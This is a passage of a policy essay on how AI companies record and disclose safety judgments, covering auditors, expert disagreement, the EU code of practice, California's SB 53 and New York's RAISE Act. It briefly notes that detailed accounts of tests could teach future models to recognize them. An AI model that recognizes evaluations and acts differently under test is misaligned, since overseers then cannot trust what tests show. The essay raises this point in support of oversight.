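It also concerns whether competitors should learn from the evidence. In 2025 METR agreed that Anthropic could redact details of how it filtered its training data, partly because the details might have helped competitors. But filtering can also be a safety measure, and one benefit Cotra wants is for competitors to learn about such measures.

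A reasonable division is to let auditors confirm facts in private and to have judgments argued in public. For example, an auditor can check the logs to confirm whether testers used 50 million tokens per attempt, and readers lose little by not seeing the logs. Whether that was enough is a judgment, and there is no special reason to expect the auditor to get it right. When AI safety researchers scored research proposals for TASTE, their first scores agreed barely more often than chance. If experts disagree that much, a single auditor's verdict on a hard question is weak evidence, and readers need the reasons and data behind it.

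This division doesn't work when the evidence is dangerous to publish. Nobody should publish the steps a model suggested for making a virus, and detailed accounts of a test could teach future models to recognize it. In those cases, a company could show the evidence to several experts with different views and publish each one's conclusion, including any dissent. The public needs a short record of each important judgment, with the evidence attached for anyone who wants to check. The Nimrod's enormous safety case showed that publishing everything isn't a solution.

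### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring such a record. Companies that sign it must report to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable and how outside advice affected the decision. They must attach outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, or explain why no outsider took part. They must also keep their documentation for at least ten years. The code doesn't require them to list each expert's estimate or record disagreements.

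California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require outside reviewers, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

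SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that a risk was very low when its records contained an expert's estimate of 30%, the state's lawyers could ask why. That would make judgment records more useful, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to discourage people from writing down dissent. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring developers to keep the record, including the dissent, and making a missing record a violation in itself.
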